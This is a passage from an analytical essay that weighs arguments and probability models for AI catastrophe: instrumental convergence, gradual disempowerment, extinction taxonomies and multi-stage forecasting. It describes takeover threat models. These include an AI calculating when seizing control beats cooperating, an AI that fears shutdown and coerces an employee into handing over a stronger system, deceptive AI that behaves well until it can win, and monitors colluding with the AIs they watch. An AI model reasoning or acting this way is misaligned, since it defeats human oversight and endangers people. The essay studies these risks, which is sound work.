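Nobody can rerun 1914, but biologists can start several populations of bacteria in the same conditions and compare how they evolve. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* in identical conditions, with a limited supply of glucose, and the experiment has continued ever since. Zion, Katz and Hershberg recount in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) that all the populations became fitter along similar curves, often through mutations in the same places. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved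 the ability to eat it, after about 30,000 generations, because this took many mutations in a fairly specific order.

Zion and colleagues gave five populations no fresh food for six years. Excluding strains with unusually high mutation rates, about 88.5% of the mutations fell in places that had mutated in at least two populations, although those places make up less than 6% of the genome. But about a third of these places also showed signs of contingency, because mutations there tended to occur alongside mutations elsewhere.

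Different paths can therefore lead to the same broad outcome, such as faster growth, while the details depend on the path. "Humanity permanently loses control of its future" is also a broad outcome, so paths are more likely to converge on it than on any particular story about a virus or a war. But the bacteria converged because every flask put them under the same pressure, so anyone who thinks that AI's possible futures converge needs to identify a comparable pressure.

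### Power is useful for almost any goal

One candidate is the behaviour of the AI itself. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed between 2008 and 2012, some things help with nearly any goal. An AI can't cure cancer or make paperclips if someone has switched it off, and it can do more of either with more money and computers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out how this is supposed to lead to catastrophe. In slightly simplified form, the premises are:

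1. Advanced AI agents will have goals and choose effective ways to achieve them.
2. Power is useful for most possible goals, so agents will tend to pursue it by default.
3. Developers can't be very confident, before they deploy a new agent, that training has removed this tendency.
4. An agent with superhuman abilities that values power would endanger humanity, for example because it would probably succeed in getting it.

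If these premises hold, it matters little who builds the AI or what they want it to do.

Tarsney makes the second premise precise by treating an unknown agent's goals as random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. For example, an agent might face two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other letting it choose among nine others. Its favourite of the ten is behind the second door nine times out of ten, so an observer who knows nothing about its goals should expect it to choose that door.

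The same method gives no prediction if each door leads to a choice of five outcomes. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so some gaps of this kind are unavoidable. Instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For example, a door that leads to a choice of all ten outcomes is at least as good as any other door, whatever the agent wants.

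In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad doubts this argument and separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The first doesn't imply the second, because agents usually care about several things. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim is stronger still, since most people want some money but hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

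An AI would also have to be badly misaligned. Thorstad notes that a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The standard examples of misaligned goals come from very simple systems, such as an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

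The refusal shows that the model understands the moral problem. But an intelligent agent could understand human values without sharing them, so the refusal is weaker evidence about the third premise, which concerns how a far more capable system would act if it could take control.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to defend part of the thesis against a related critique by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, so it needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing the direction of this effect without its size gives only "an incentive, not a prediction".

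An invented example shows why the size matters. Suppose an AI could achieve 95% of what it wants by cooperating with people, or all of it by seizing control. If an attempt to seize control had a 10% chance of failing and leaving it with nothing, the attempt would achieve 90% on average, so the AI would do better to cooperate. If a more capable AI would fail only 1% of the time, the attempt would achieve 99% on average, and the AI would do better to try it. Good behaviour from weaker systems would then be poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave. An AI that gave enough weight to human welfare would still cooperate even if it were certain of success, which is why so much depends on the third premise.

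The evidence from 2026 is stronger for the first premise than for the second. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, discusses the OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, so AI can clearly carry out long plans. But the essay's author, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, thought that when the models of mid-2026 misbehave, they generally do so in ways related to the task, which the essay calls "bounded misalignment". They might follow the letter of an instruction, or break a common-sense rule to get the task done, but they don't usually pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. The author accepts that scheming could emerge as models improve and would then be harder to detect.

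### Competition selects for handing over control

Different paths might also converge because of the environment in which people build and use AI. In a 2021 essay, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to much the same result whichever people, companies or machines take part. In his main example, companies hand management over to AI because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Replacing the head of any one company wouldn't change the outcome, because a rival would automate instead.

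Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which covers politics and culture as well as the economy. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. AI becomes able to do most of what people do, at lower cost.
2. Companies and states that delegate more to AI outcompete those that delegate less.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they serve people less once AI can replace these.
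4. By the time people want control back, they no longer have the means to take it.

Suppose that AI-run companies begin with 1% of an economy and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. The AI-run companies will make up half of the economy after about 34 years and 99% after about 69. These figures are the same whichever companies automated first. If AI-run companies started with 2% instead of 1%, they would reach half only about five years sooner. This is convergence in Ben-Menahem's sense, but it depends on the growth advantage lasting for decades.

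A government could remove that advantage, for instance by making companies liable for what their AI does or by requiring that humans make certain decisions. Windows on Theory argues that a permanent underclass is not a stable outcome in a democracy, because voters who suffered would force the government to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, notes that competition doesn't always make products less safe, since customers also value reliability. If each AI does what its owner wants, people can also ask their AIs to warn them about the danger and help them agree on a solution.

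A warning may not help those who would lose too much by acting alone, though. A country that restricts AI-run companies could fall behind one that doesn't, and no world government can make both stop. But the two countries could still prevent catastrophe by acting together, like the two AI companies in the earlier example. The difficulty of coordinating would make a good outcome hard to reach, but it doesn't show that nearly all paths miss it.

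The fourth premise is the weakest. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence on AI is not the same as permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could never reverse it. One possible explanation is that AI-run police and armies would make revolts and strikes useless, but this adds an assumption about who controls those systems.

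Some evidence of delegation already exists. Sienicki and Sienicki describe AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that used language models to improve algorithms, including some used to develop AI. The evidence on whether institutions can respond is mixed. Windows on Theory observes that legislatures and courts in the United States have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check, but it also describes fear or dislike of AI as a rare issue that unites voters of both main parties. None of this is strong evidence about whether a loss of control would be permanent.

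### An easy ending and an unpredictable route

Soares's comparison with Magnus Carlsen relies on a more general idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the route. This can happen in at least two ways. An ice cube in a cup of hot tea will melt because hardly any of the ways its molecules could move would keep it frozen. Carlsen will beat an amateur because he can respond to whatever the amateur tries and steer the game back towards checkmate.

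The book's argument combines the two. Training gives an AI preferences that its makers did not intend and could not have foreseen. Very few of the strange preferences it might end up with would be best satisfied by a world full of flourishing people, just as very few arrangements of molecules keep the ice frozen. A superintelligence, like Carlsen, could find a way around whatever people did to stop it. The details of its preferences and its plan would then make little difference to what happens to us.

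Critics can object to both parts of this argument. Counting possible preferences would settle the matter only if training picked among them more or less at random, but developers select for helpful behaviour. If training on human writing makes decent preferences much more likely, it doesn't matter that they are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. People are confident that Carlsen would beat an amateur because they have seen thousands of his games. The amateur also has no grandmaster to help her and can't stop him from learning chess in the first place.

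Windows on Theory questions whether humanity would face such an opponent all at once. The essay describes the book's story of an escaped AI as less realistic than *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which each AI in a series helps build and align the next. It also says that such a gradual path would give some warning. As long as misalignment stays bounded, developers can use AIs to monitor one another, and more monitoring will catch more failures. This would stop working if the monitors colluded with the systems they were watching.

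The essay suggests thinking of misalignment as something that changes continuously as each AI helps to build the next. In the simplest model of this kind, the level of misalignment, *m*, changes at a rate proportional to itself:

d*m*/d*t* = *km*, so *m*(*t*) = *m*(0)e^(*kt*).

After 30 generations of AI, misalignment will be about 20 times greater if *k* is 0.1 per generation, and about a twentieth of its original level if *k* is −0.1. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on whether *k* is above or below zero, even slightly. The initial level, *m*(0), affects only how long misalignment takes to reach a given level.

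The author doubts that *k* would be exactly zero and is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink, which would take effort and investment rather than new discoveries. Pessimists expect misalignment to grow. On either view, many paths could lead to the same outcome once misalignment is growing or shrinking, but which of the two happens could depend on a few decisions about how to train and test AI.

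Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the direction can't be determined from measurements of weaker systems. Developers can learn from failures only while an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, and their methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. An AI that understood this could behave well until it could win. This is a good reason not to treat years of safe use as proof of safety. But it doesn't show that every method will fail, and confidence in the endpoint argument depends on nearly all of them failing.

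### Five routes to extinction

Forecasters often support a pessimistic forecast by listing many ways AI could kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) provides a useful list for testing whether these routes have a common cause. It sorts every possible case of AI killing all or almost all humans into five categories, based on who, if anyone, intended to kill. The categories cover every case by definition, so their completeness is not evidence of how likely any of them is. The taxonomy leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and it presents the killings as possibilities to avoid, not as inevitable.

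Each category has one story. In the first, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and become the majority of voters. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than farms, and most of the remaining people starve, although nobody set out to kill them. In the second, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line, and a small clash escalates into a global war. In the third, robotics companies come into conflict with governments. One company releases a disease after secretly vaccinating its own staff, hoping to bargain with the vaccine.

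In the fourth story, people who want humanity to die practise their attack in simulated worlds until it works. In the last, an AI that runs a social media service worries that someone might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more powerful AI, and the two take over the internet. They later decide they no longer need people.

Two features of these stories are relevant to the arguments for convergence: whether the AI disobeys the people in charge of it and whether competition drives events.

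| Who intends to kill | Could it happen with obedient AI? | Does competition drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Perhaps, but the robots come to have no owners | Yes, between machines and people |
| States | Yes | Yes, between countries |
| A company | Yes | Yes, between companies and governments |
| Individuals | Yes | Hardly |
| AI | No | Partly, because AI-run companies do better |

Only the last story clearly needs an AI that seeks power for its own purposes, so instrumental convergence can't be the common cause of all five. Competition is important in most of them but not in the one about terrorists. All five require someone to have built very capable AI, but that alone doesn't push events towards extinction. Critch and Tsimerman also chose one story to illustrate each category, so the fact that three or four involve competition doesn't show that competition is the most likely cause.

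Whether the routes to AI catastrophe share one cause or have several affects both the forecast and the remedy. A single infection can cause a fever, a cough and a headache, and one drug may cure them all. Someone with both heart disease and kidney disease has two separate problems, and a drug for the heart may damage the kidneys. If every route to catastrophe came from a failure of alignment, solving alignment would close all of them, and the forecast would be only as strong as the case that alignment will fail. If the routes have separate causes, the forecast could still hold after any one of them was ruled out, but each cause would need its own evidence, and people would have to close each route without opening another.

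### Remedies that make other routes more likely

Windows on Theory argues that the main conflict among remedies is between controlling AI and distributing it. If the greatest danger is that terrorists will use AI to make a disease, governments should restrict access to the best models. But restricting access to reduce that danger increases the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power. If that is the greatest danger, governments should make sure that the press, the courts and ordinary citizens have access to strong models too.

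If AI goes badly, the author expects a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single one is to blame, as in 1914. In one example, people blame AI for job losses, and a terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but limited attack. The US government panics and, to prevent terrorism, restricts new models to AI companies and national security agencies. This helps start an arms race, as China responds with a secret programme of its own and each side fears the other. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

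Conflicts like this make good outcomes harder to reach, but they would support strong convergence only if nearly every remedy did as much harm as good, which the essay doesn't claim. It recommends several measures that should help in most scenarios, including better alignment research, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and stronger AI tools for the bodies that oversee governments. It also says a good outcome is more likely than not. People might later reverse some of the bad outcomes it describes, such as a slide into authoritarian government, so not all of them would be AI catastrophes.

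Sienicki and Sienicki make the possibility of recovery part of their model. They use "catastrophe" for a disaster on the scale of civilisation, even if humanity later recovers. Let *p* be the probability of such a disaster, and *Q* the probability that, if it happens, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Let *g* be the probability of reaching one of those permanent outcomes without any such disaster, for example by gradually handing over control. The total probability of a permanent outcome is then

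*p*(1 − *Q*) + *g*.

With invented figures of 30% for *p*, 90% for *Q* and 5% for *g*, the total is 3% + 5%, or 8%. Even if nearly every path led to a disaster, so that *p* was close to 1, the total could still be low if humanity usually recovered. Anyone who argues that paths converge on disaster therefore also needs to argue that people couldn't recover from it. Recovery might be impossible if a hostile superintelligence caused the disaster, because it would go on opposing the survivors. People might recover from a war between automated armies, since they are spread across the world and some of them depend little on modern infrastructure.

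Safeguards, like possible futures, can share causes of failure, so a long list of them can give false comfort. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evaluation, monitoring, intervention and recovery may rely on the same institutions, infrastructure or models, so one fault could disable several of them. If a company uses copies of one model to watch its AI, review the alarms and plan the response, a blind spot in that model will affect all three tasks.

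### Reasons to expect the paths to diverge

The outcome may depend on particular decisions. Even *AI 2027*, which takes the danger very seriously, includes a decision near the end of 2027 after which humanity may or may not go extinct, so it evidently doesn't treat the earlier pressures as settling the outcome. A pessimist could answer that a good decision would only postpone the same choice, because another company would soon face it. That is plausible if nothing else changes in the meantime, but a narrow escape could also lead to a treaty or a better way of testing AI.

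The outcome may also depend on which kinds of system people build. Most formal results about power-seeking concern ideal agents that maximise a fixed reward. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the best-known theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, describes optimal behaviour under certain assumptions about rewards and the environment. A trained system may not behave optimally, or may not pursue its training reward at all. Tarsney mentions an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Tarsney thinks it's unclear whether alignment will be hard. If the two kinds of agent do differ this much, an early choice between them could determine whether the future goes well. Competition could still push developers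 towards the more dangerous kind, despite that early choice, if it turned out to be more useful.

Society can adapt as well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to change how they work and safety rules slow its use where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that an AI that badly misunderstood what people wanted would usually fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. They want governments to prepare for many possible problems instead of relying on one prediction.

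Some of this applies less well to an AI that deliberately deceives people, since it might do the minor tasks perfectly. Slow adoption in hospitals and offices also doesn't slow AI companies that use their own systems for research. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that industries such as aviation and nuclear energy have learned to manage serious hazards, but note that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the technology improves faster. Windows on Theory compares the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and raises the concern that AI may be a gradual and politically disputed problem, like climate change, until the situation suddenly changes.

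In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with several members of the *AI 2027* team and found that they disagreed less than their readers might have thought. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone developed "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon that will happen. If it takes decades, governments and companies will have many chances to respond differently, and their choices could lead to very different outcomes. If it takes only a few years, the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to how AI will spread, and less will stand in the way of the pressures that pessimists describe.

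## Counting the ways to survive and the ways to fail

Most arguments about convergence don't include numbers. To turn one into a p(doom), a forecaster usually breaks the future into parts that are easier to judge, gives each part a probability and combines the results. Her answer depends heavily on which parts she picks.

Suppose two people estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity within a hundred years. One thinks of four defences, any one of which would save everyone, and gives each an even chance of working if the ones before it have failed. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The other person gives humanity a 95% chance of surviving each decade it reaches. To survive the century, humanity must survive all ten decades, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about 40% for catastrophe.

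Neither way of dividing the century uses a number that sounds extreme, and both are logically sound. Critch and Tsimerman note that, logically, humanity survives only if it prevents all five of the routes to extinction they describe. It is also true that extinction happens only if everything that might have prevented it fails.

### What has to go right

People kept asking Soares how he could be so confident that humanity would hit a target as narrow as catastrophe. Posting as So8res in 2022, he replied that survival is the narrow target, and listed about fifteen things that have to go right for humanity to survive.

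Several of the conditions concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI to stop the world from being destroyed, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build the system, align it and use it, so it probably has to be several years ahead of everyone else or have only cautious and friendly rivals. Governments must also not get in the way.

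Other conditions for survival concern technical alignment. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their work must shape how developers build AGI. They must do much of this before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can avoid deploying a misaligned one until they finish. Unless many people can work on the problems at once, the researchers will need a lot of time.

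The rest concern the organisation that gets there first. Its team must care about alignment in the right way, its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and its staff must recognise warning signs. It must also avoid splits and leaks, which could cut the time it has for alignment from, say, three years to six months.

If these were fifteen independent conditions with an 80% chance each, humanity would have about a 3.5% chance of meeting them all. Soares doesn't do this calculation, and he accepts that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Some conditions can also replace others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make good teamwork or international coordination unnecessary.

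Correlation between the conditions for survival can make a large difference to the forecast. Suppose there are 15 conditions, and a forecaster has a 5% credence that humanity will become competent enough to meet them all. She has a 95% credence that it will stay as it is, with an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. Her probability of survival is slightly above 5%, and it stays above 5% however many conditions she adds. If she made the same mistake as with the ten Earths and treated the conditions as independent, each with its average chance of 52.5%, she would get about 0.006%.

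Soares makes the same point without numbers. He writes that his probability of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's future competence, however many problems he lists. He thinks such an error is unlikely partly because of COVID-19, when, by his account, the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. The Windows on Theory essay uses the same pandemic as an example of a quick response, so the evidence can be read in more than one way. Soares's other sources of hope are that his whole model is wrong and that humanity survives by luck.

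A commenter objected that the post omits one of its premises, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human study of the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. Unlike taking over the world, Go has fixed rules and a program can play it millions of times, and Bensinger himself called the example a strong hint rather than a proof.

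Another objection is that survival may not require everything on such a list. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised it in an exchange with Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. To illustrate the style of argument, Soares had supposed that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity surely has some chance even if one condition fails, for example if AGI arrives sooner but alignment is easy.

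Suppose someone is 60% confident that all three are necessary, and gives survival a 70% chance if they aren't. Her overall probability of survival is 0.6 × 0.225 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 41.5%, nearly twice the original 22.5%. Assuming that all three are necessary can therefore affect the result as much as any of the three percentages.

### Four layers of defence

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the future so that catastrophe needs many failures. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways:

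- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count an AI that holds political power but leaves people free in private. AI catastrophe as defined here includes that case, so its probability would be somewhat higher than theirs.

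They find a serious problem with each story. A technical plateau would have to last for thousands of years, despite the money and talent companies are putting into progress. It would also have to halt progress early, because millions of systems with only human-level abilities could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. A ban would have to last just as long, although every country and company would gain by breaking it.

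Survival doesn't require a benevolent AI, only one with no reason to destroy us, which makes alignment sound easier. Such an AI might care only about mathematics, or leave for space. But if a harmless AI left, its makers would build another that stayed and was useful. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, even as AIs gain new abilities that existing safeguards weren't designed for.

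Cappelen and colleagues compare the four layers to coins that humanity tosses in turn, stopping as soon as one lands heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. If T, C, A and O stand for the failure of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, then

P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T, C) × P(O | T, C, A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The equation is exact whether or not the layers are independent, provided that each number really is conditional on the earlier failures.

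They explain the condition with someone stranded on a desert island, where either of two companies might send a boat. The second company helps only if it would send a boat when the first did not. If a storm may have kept the first company's boats in port, the second company's usual record overstates its chance of sending one.

A forecaster estimating whether oversight would succeed must likewise assume that science didn't stall, governments didn't agree on a ban and the AIs have goals that conflict with human survival. Those goals would also make the AIs harder to control, so someone who would normally give oversight a 50% chance of success might give it only 20% under these assumptions.

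A success in one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, the survivors might have agreed on a ban.

The paper works out the result for five imaginary forecasters. The middle columns give the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

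| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine about each layer's chance of working. Because they also differ by a factor of nine about its chance of failing, their estimates of destruction differ by 9⁴, or 6,561. A more hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer between 5% and 25%, ends up between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower end, which seems to be a slip, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

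Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance can keep the total risk under 5% only by giving alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of saving humanity in the remaining cases. This is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses the danger.

It doesn't support any particular number, though. The moderate optimist gets 6.25% by giving even odds to each of four layers. If she had divided the same defences into two layers and still given each even odds, she would have got 25%, and with eight layers she would have got 0.4%.

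### What near-certainty requires

Even the paper's pessimist gives a probability of destruction far below the 95% or 99.9% that some real forecasters give. If four layers are equally reliable and the probability of destruction is 99%, each must fail with probability *f*, where *f*⁴ = 0.99. Then *f* is about 0.9975, so each layer has roughly one chance in 400 of working.

| Probability of destruction | Each layer fails with probability | Each layer's chance of working |
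|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.974 | about 1 in 38 |
| 95% | 0.987 | about 1 in 78 |
| 99% | 0.9975 | about 1 in 400 |
| 99.9% | 0.99975 | about 1 in 4,000 |

The layers needn't be equal, but none of them can be much better than this, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. Someone who thinks a lasting ban has a 3% chance if science doesn't stall can't consistently put the chance of destruction above 97%, however hopeless she considers alignment and oversight.

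A weather forecaster could justify saying "99.75%" by making thousands of forecasts at that confidence and being wrong about once in 400. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting superintelligence or treaties against it, so the confidence would have to come from an argument.

A shared cause can justify some of these high probabilities. If incompetence stops governments from agreeing on a ban, then the ban's failure is evidence that the same civilisation will also bungle alignment and oversight, which raises the later factors in the product towards 1. But it doesn't raise the first factor, the probability that science won't stall, because that depends mostly on facts about computing and intelligence. A pessimist who wants 99% overall needs to be at least 99% sure that science won't stall, even if every other factor is 1.

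A proof of impossibility would be a stronger argument, but it would have to cover more than control. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. If he is right, oversight fails, but an uncontrolled AI with no interest in harming people would still leave them alive. To rule out this outcome too, he needs to show that such an AI almost certainly won't exist or won't stay harmless, not just that nobody can guarantee one.

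Conditional forecasts require less confidence that each remaining layer will fail. If someone builds a superintelligence, both plateaus have already failed, and a forecaster who then puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% needs alignment and oversight each to fail with probability 0.995. Each then has about a 1 in 200 chance of working, which is still very low but twice what the unconditional forecast allows. Soares's 95% forecast assumes current trends continue, which similarly sets aside a ban, so the other three layers must each have about a 98.3% chance of failing.

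### Routes that nobody listed

The four stories might not be the only ways to survive. Cappelen and colleagues mention several odd cases, such as dangerous AIs that keep one another in check, people who copy their minds into computers and join the machines, and an AI that happens to malfunction every time it attacks. They treat most of these as special cases of alignment or oversight. They also say one could add a layer for "other survival stories", but leave the calculation to the reader.

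If some unlisted route has a 10% chance of saving humanity after the four listed layers have failed, it multiplies the probability of destruction by 0.9. The moderate optimist's estimate barely changes, from 6.25% to 5.6%, but a forecast of 99% falls to 89.1%. Even a forecaster who was certain that all four layers would fail couldn't go above 90%.

According to a summary of his replies in the exchange with Carlsmith, Soares places most of his hope for the future in a surprise that he hasn't yet thought of. Someone with a very high p(doom) must therefore be confident that no such surprise will save humanity, as well as pessimistic about everything on the list.

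A list of routes to catastrophe may also be incomplete. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes this point in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Harms suggests that someone might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others are aligned, or people might gradually lose out to machines. The blogger had, however, estimated misuse separately, at 8%.

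If an unlisted danger has a 10% chance of destroying humanity in the futures that otherwise go well, including it raises the moderate optimist's estimate of catastrophe from 6.25% to 15.6%, but raises a 99% estimate only to 99.1%. Unlisted dangers should therefore worry optimists most, while unlisted ways to survive mainly weaken extreme pessimists' forecasts.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a common way of making almost anything look improbable. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, which made Trump's overall chance about 2% at most.

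By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's even odds for each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Silver's likelier error was to assume that a candidate who had passed four difficult stages would still have no better than even odds at each of the next two. The entry doesn't criticize him for giving Trump a low chance at the start, when many people were surprised by Trump's success.

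A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of successive stages can go wrong in three ways. She may not update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. She may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. And she may avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1 because they sound arrogant, so every extra stage lowers the final probability.

Soares thought Carlsmith had made this mistake. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the risk that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of several steps and got roughly 5%, which he raised to above 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. Soares observed that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will drift towards even odds at each step. Even odds give about 1.6% over six steps and 12.5% over three,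 and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

He then tried the exercise himself. For a version with three steps, he gave 85% that it would be possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, 95% that dangerous versions would be much easier to build than safe ones and still attractive to deploy, and 95% that they would then disempower humanity. Multiplied together, these give 77%. For the version with six steps, he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which give 69%. His answer to the same question fell eight points when he split it into more steps, and he thought both totals were too low.

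Carlsmith had also stated his case as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. Soares replied that this doesn't remove the bias, because survival still needs only one success. He thought a fair test would compare a list of everything that must happen for catastrophe with the same kind of list for survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that the report's question is whether humanity avoids catastrophe rather than whether it reaches a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. A world that reaches 2070 unharmed but still can't control its AI would count as a success on Carlsmith's question.

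Some criticism of multi-stage estimates goes too far. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, and it is the right method when a prediction requires many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a person being struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, shortly after he wins the lottery. Where steps have a hidden connection, Carlsmith suggests making their shared cause a separate step. In Silver's case, one could first estimate the probability that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then estimate his chances with and without that advantage.

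Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky used one of his estimates as a bad example. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work for him. He pointed out that each of his probabilities was already conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. Businesses also use the method to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and he thinks it works much better for them than guessing the final figure. They can check each step against thousands of past visitors, but nobody can do that for superintelligence.

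Calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. The blogger gave humanity a 10% chance of never building dangerous AI, a 70% chance that ordinary training would make it safe, a 70% chance that better methods would work if that failed, a 60% chance of shutting the AI down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat us anyway. He multiplied the five chances of failure, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, to get about 2.6%.

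Harms objected that some of the evidence for better methods, such as steering an AI with rewards, also supported ordinary training. The estimate had already assumed that ordinary training failed, so the blogger was counting the same evidence twice. Harms asked why the two steps weren't combined into one, with a 91% chance of success. That would leave the total unchanged, but someone asked only "Will anyone solve alignment?" might well say 80%, which would raise the total to 5.8%, more than double the original.

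The fallacy affects pessimists as well as optimists. In the four-layer model, catastrophe requires many failures, so the fallacy tends to make catastrophe look too unlikely. It tends to make survival look too unlikely in Soares's list, where survival requires many successes. Cappelen and colleagues use their model to argue that the risk is at least about 5%, so their conclusion would be stronger if the model underestimates the risk. Soares's conclusion would be weaker if his list underestimates the chance of survival.

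### Adding up too many dangers

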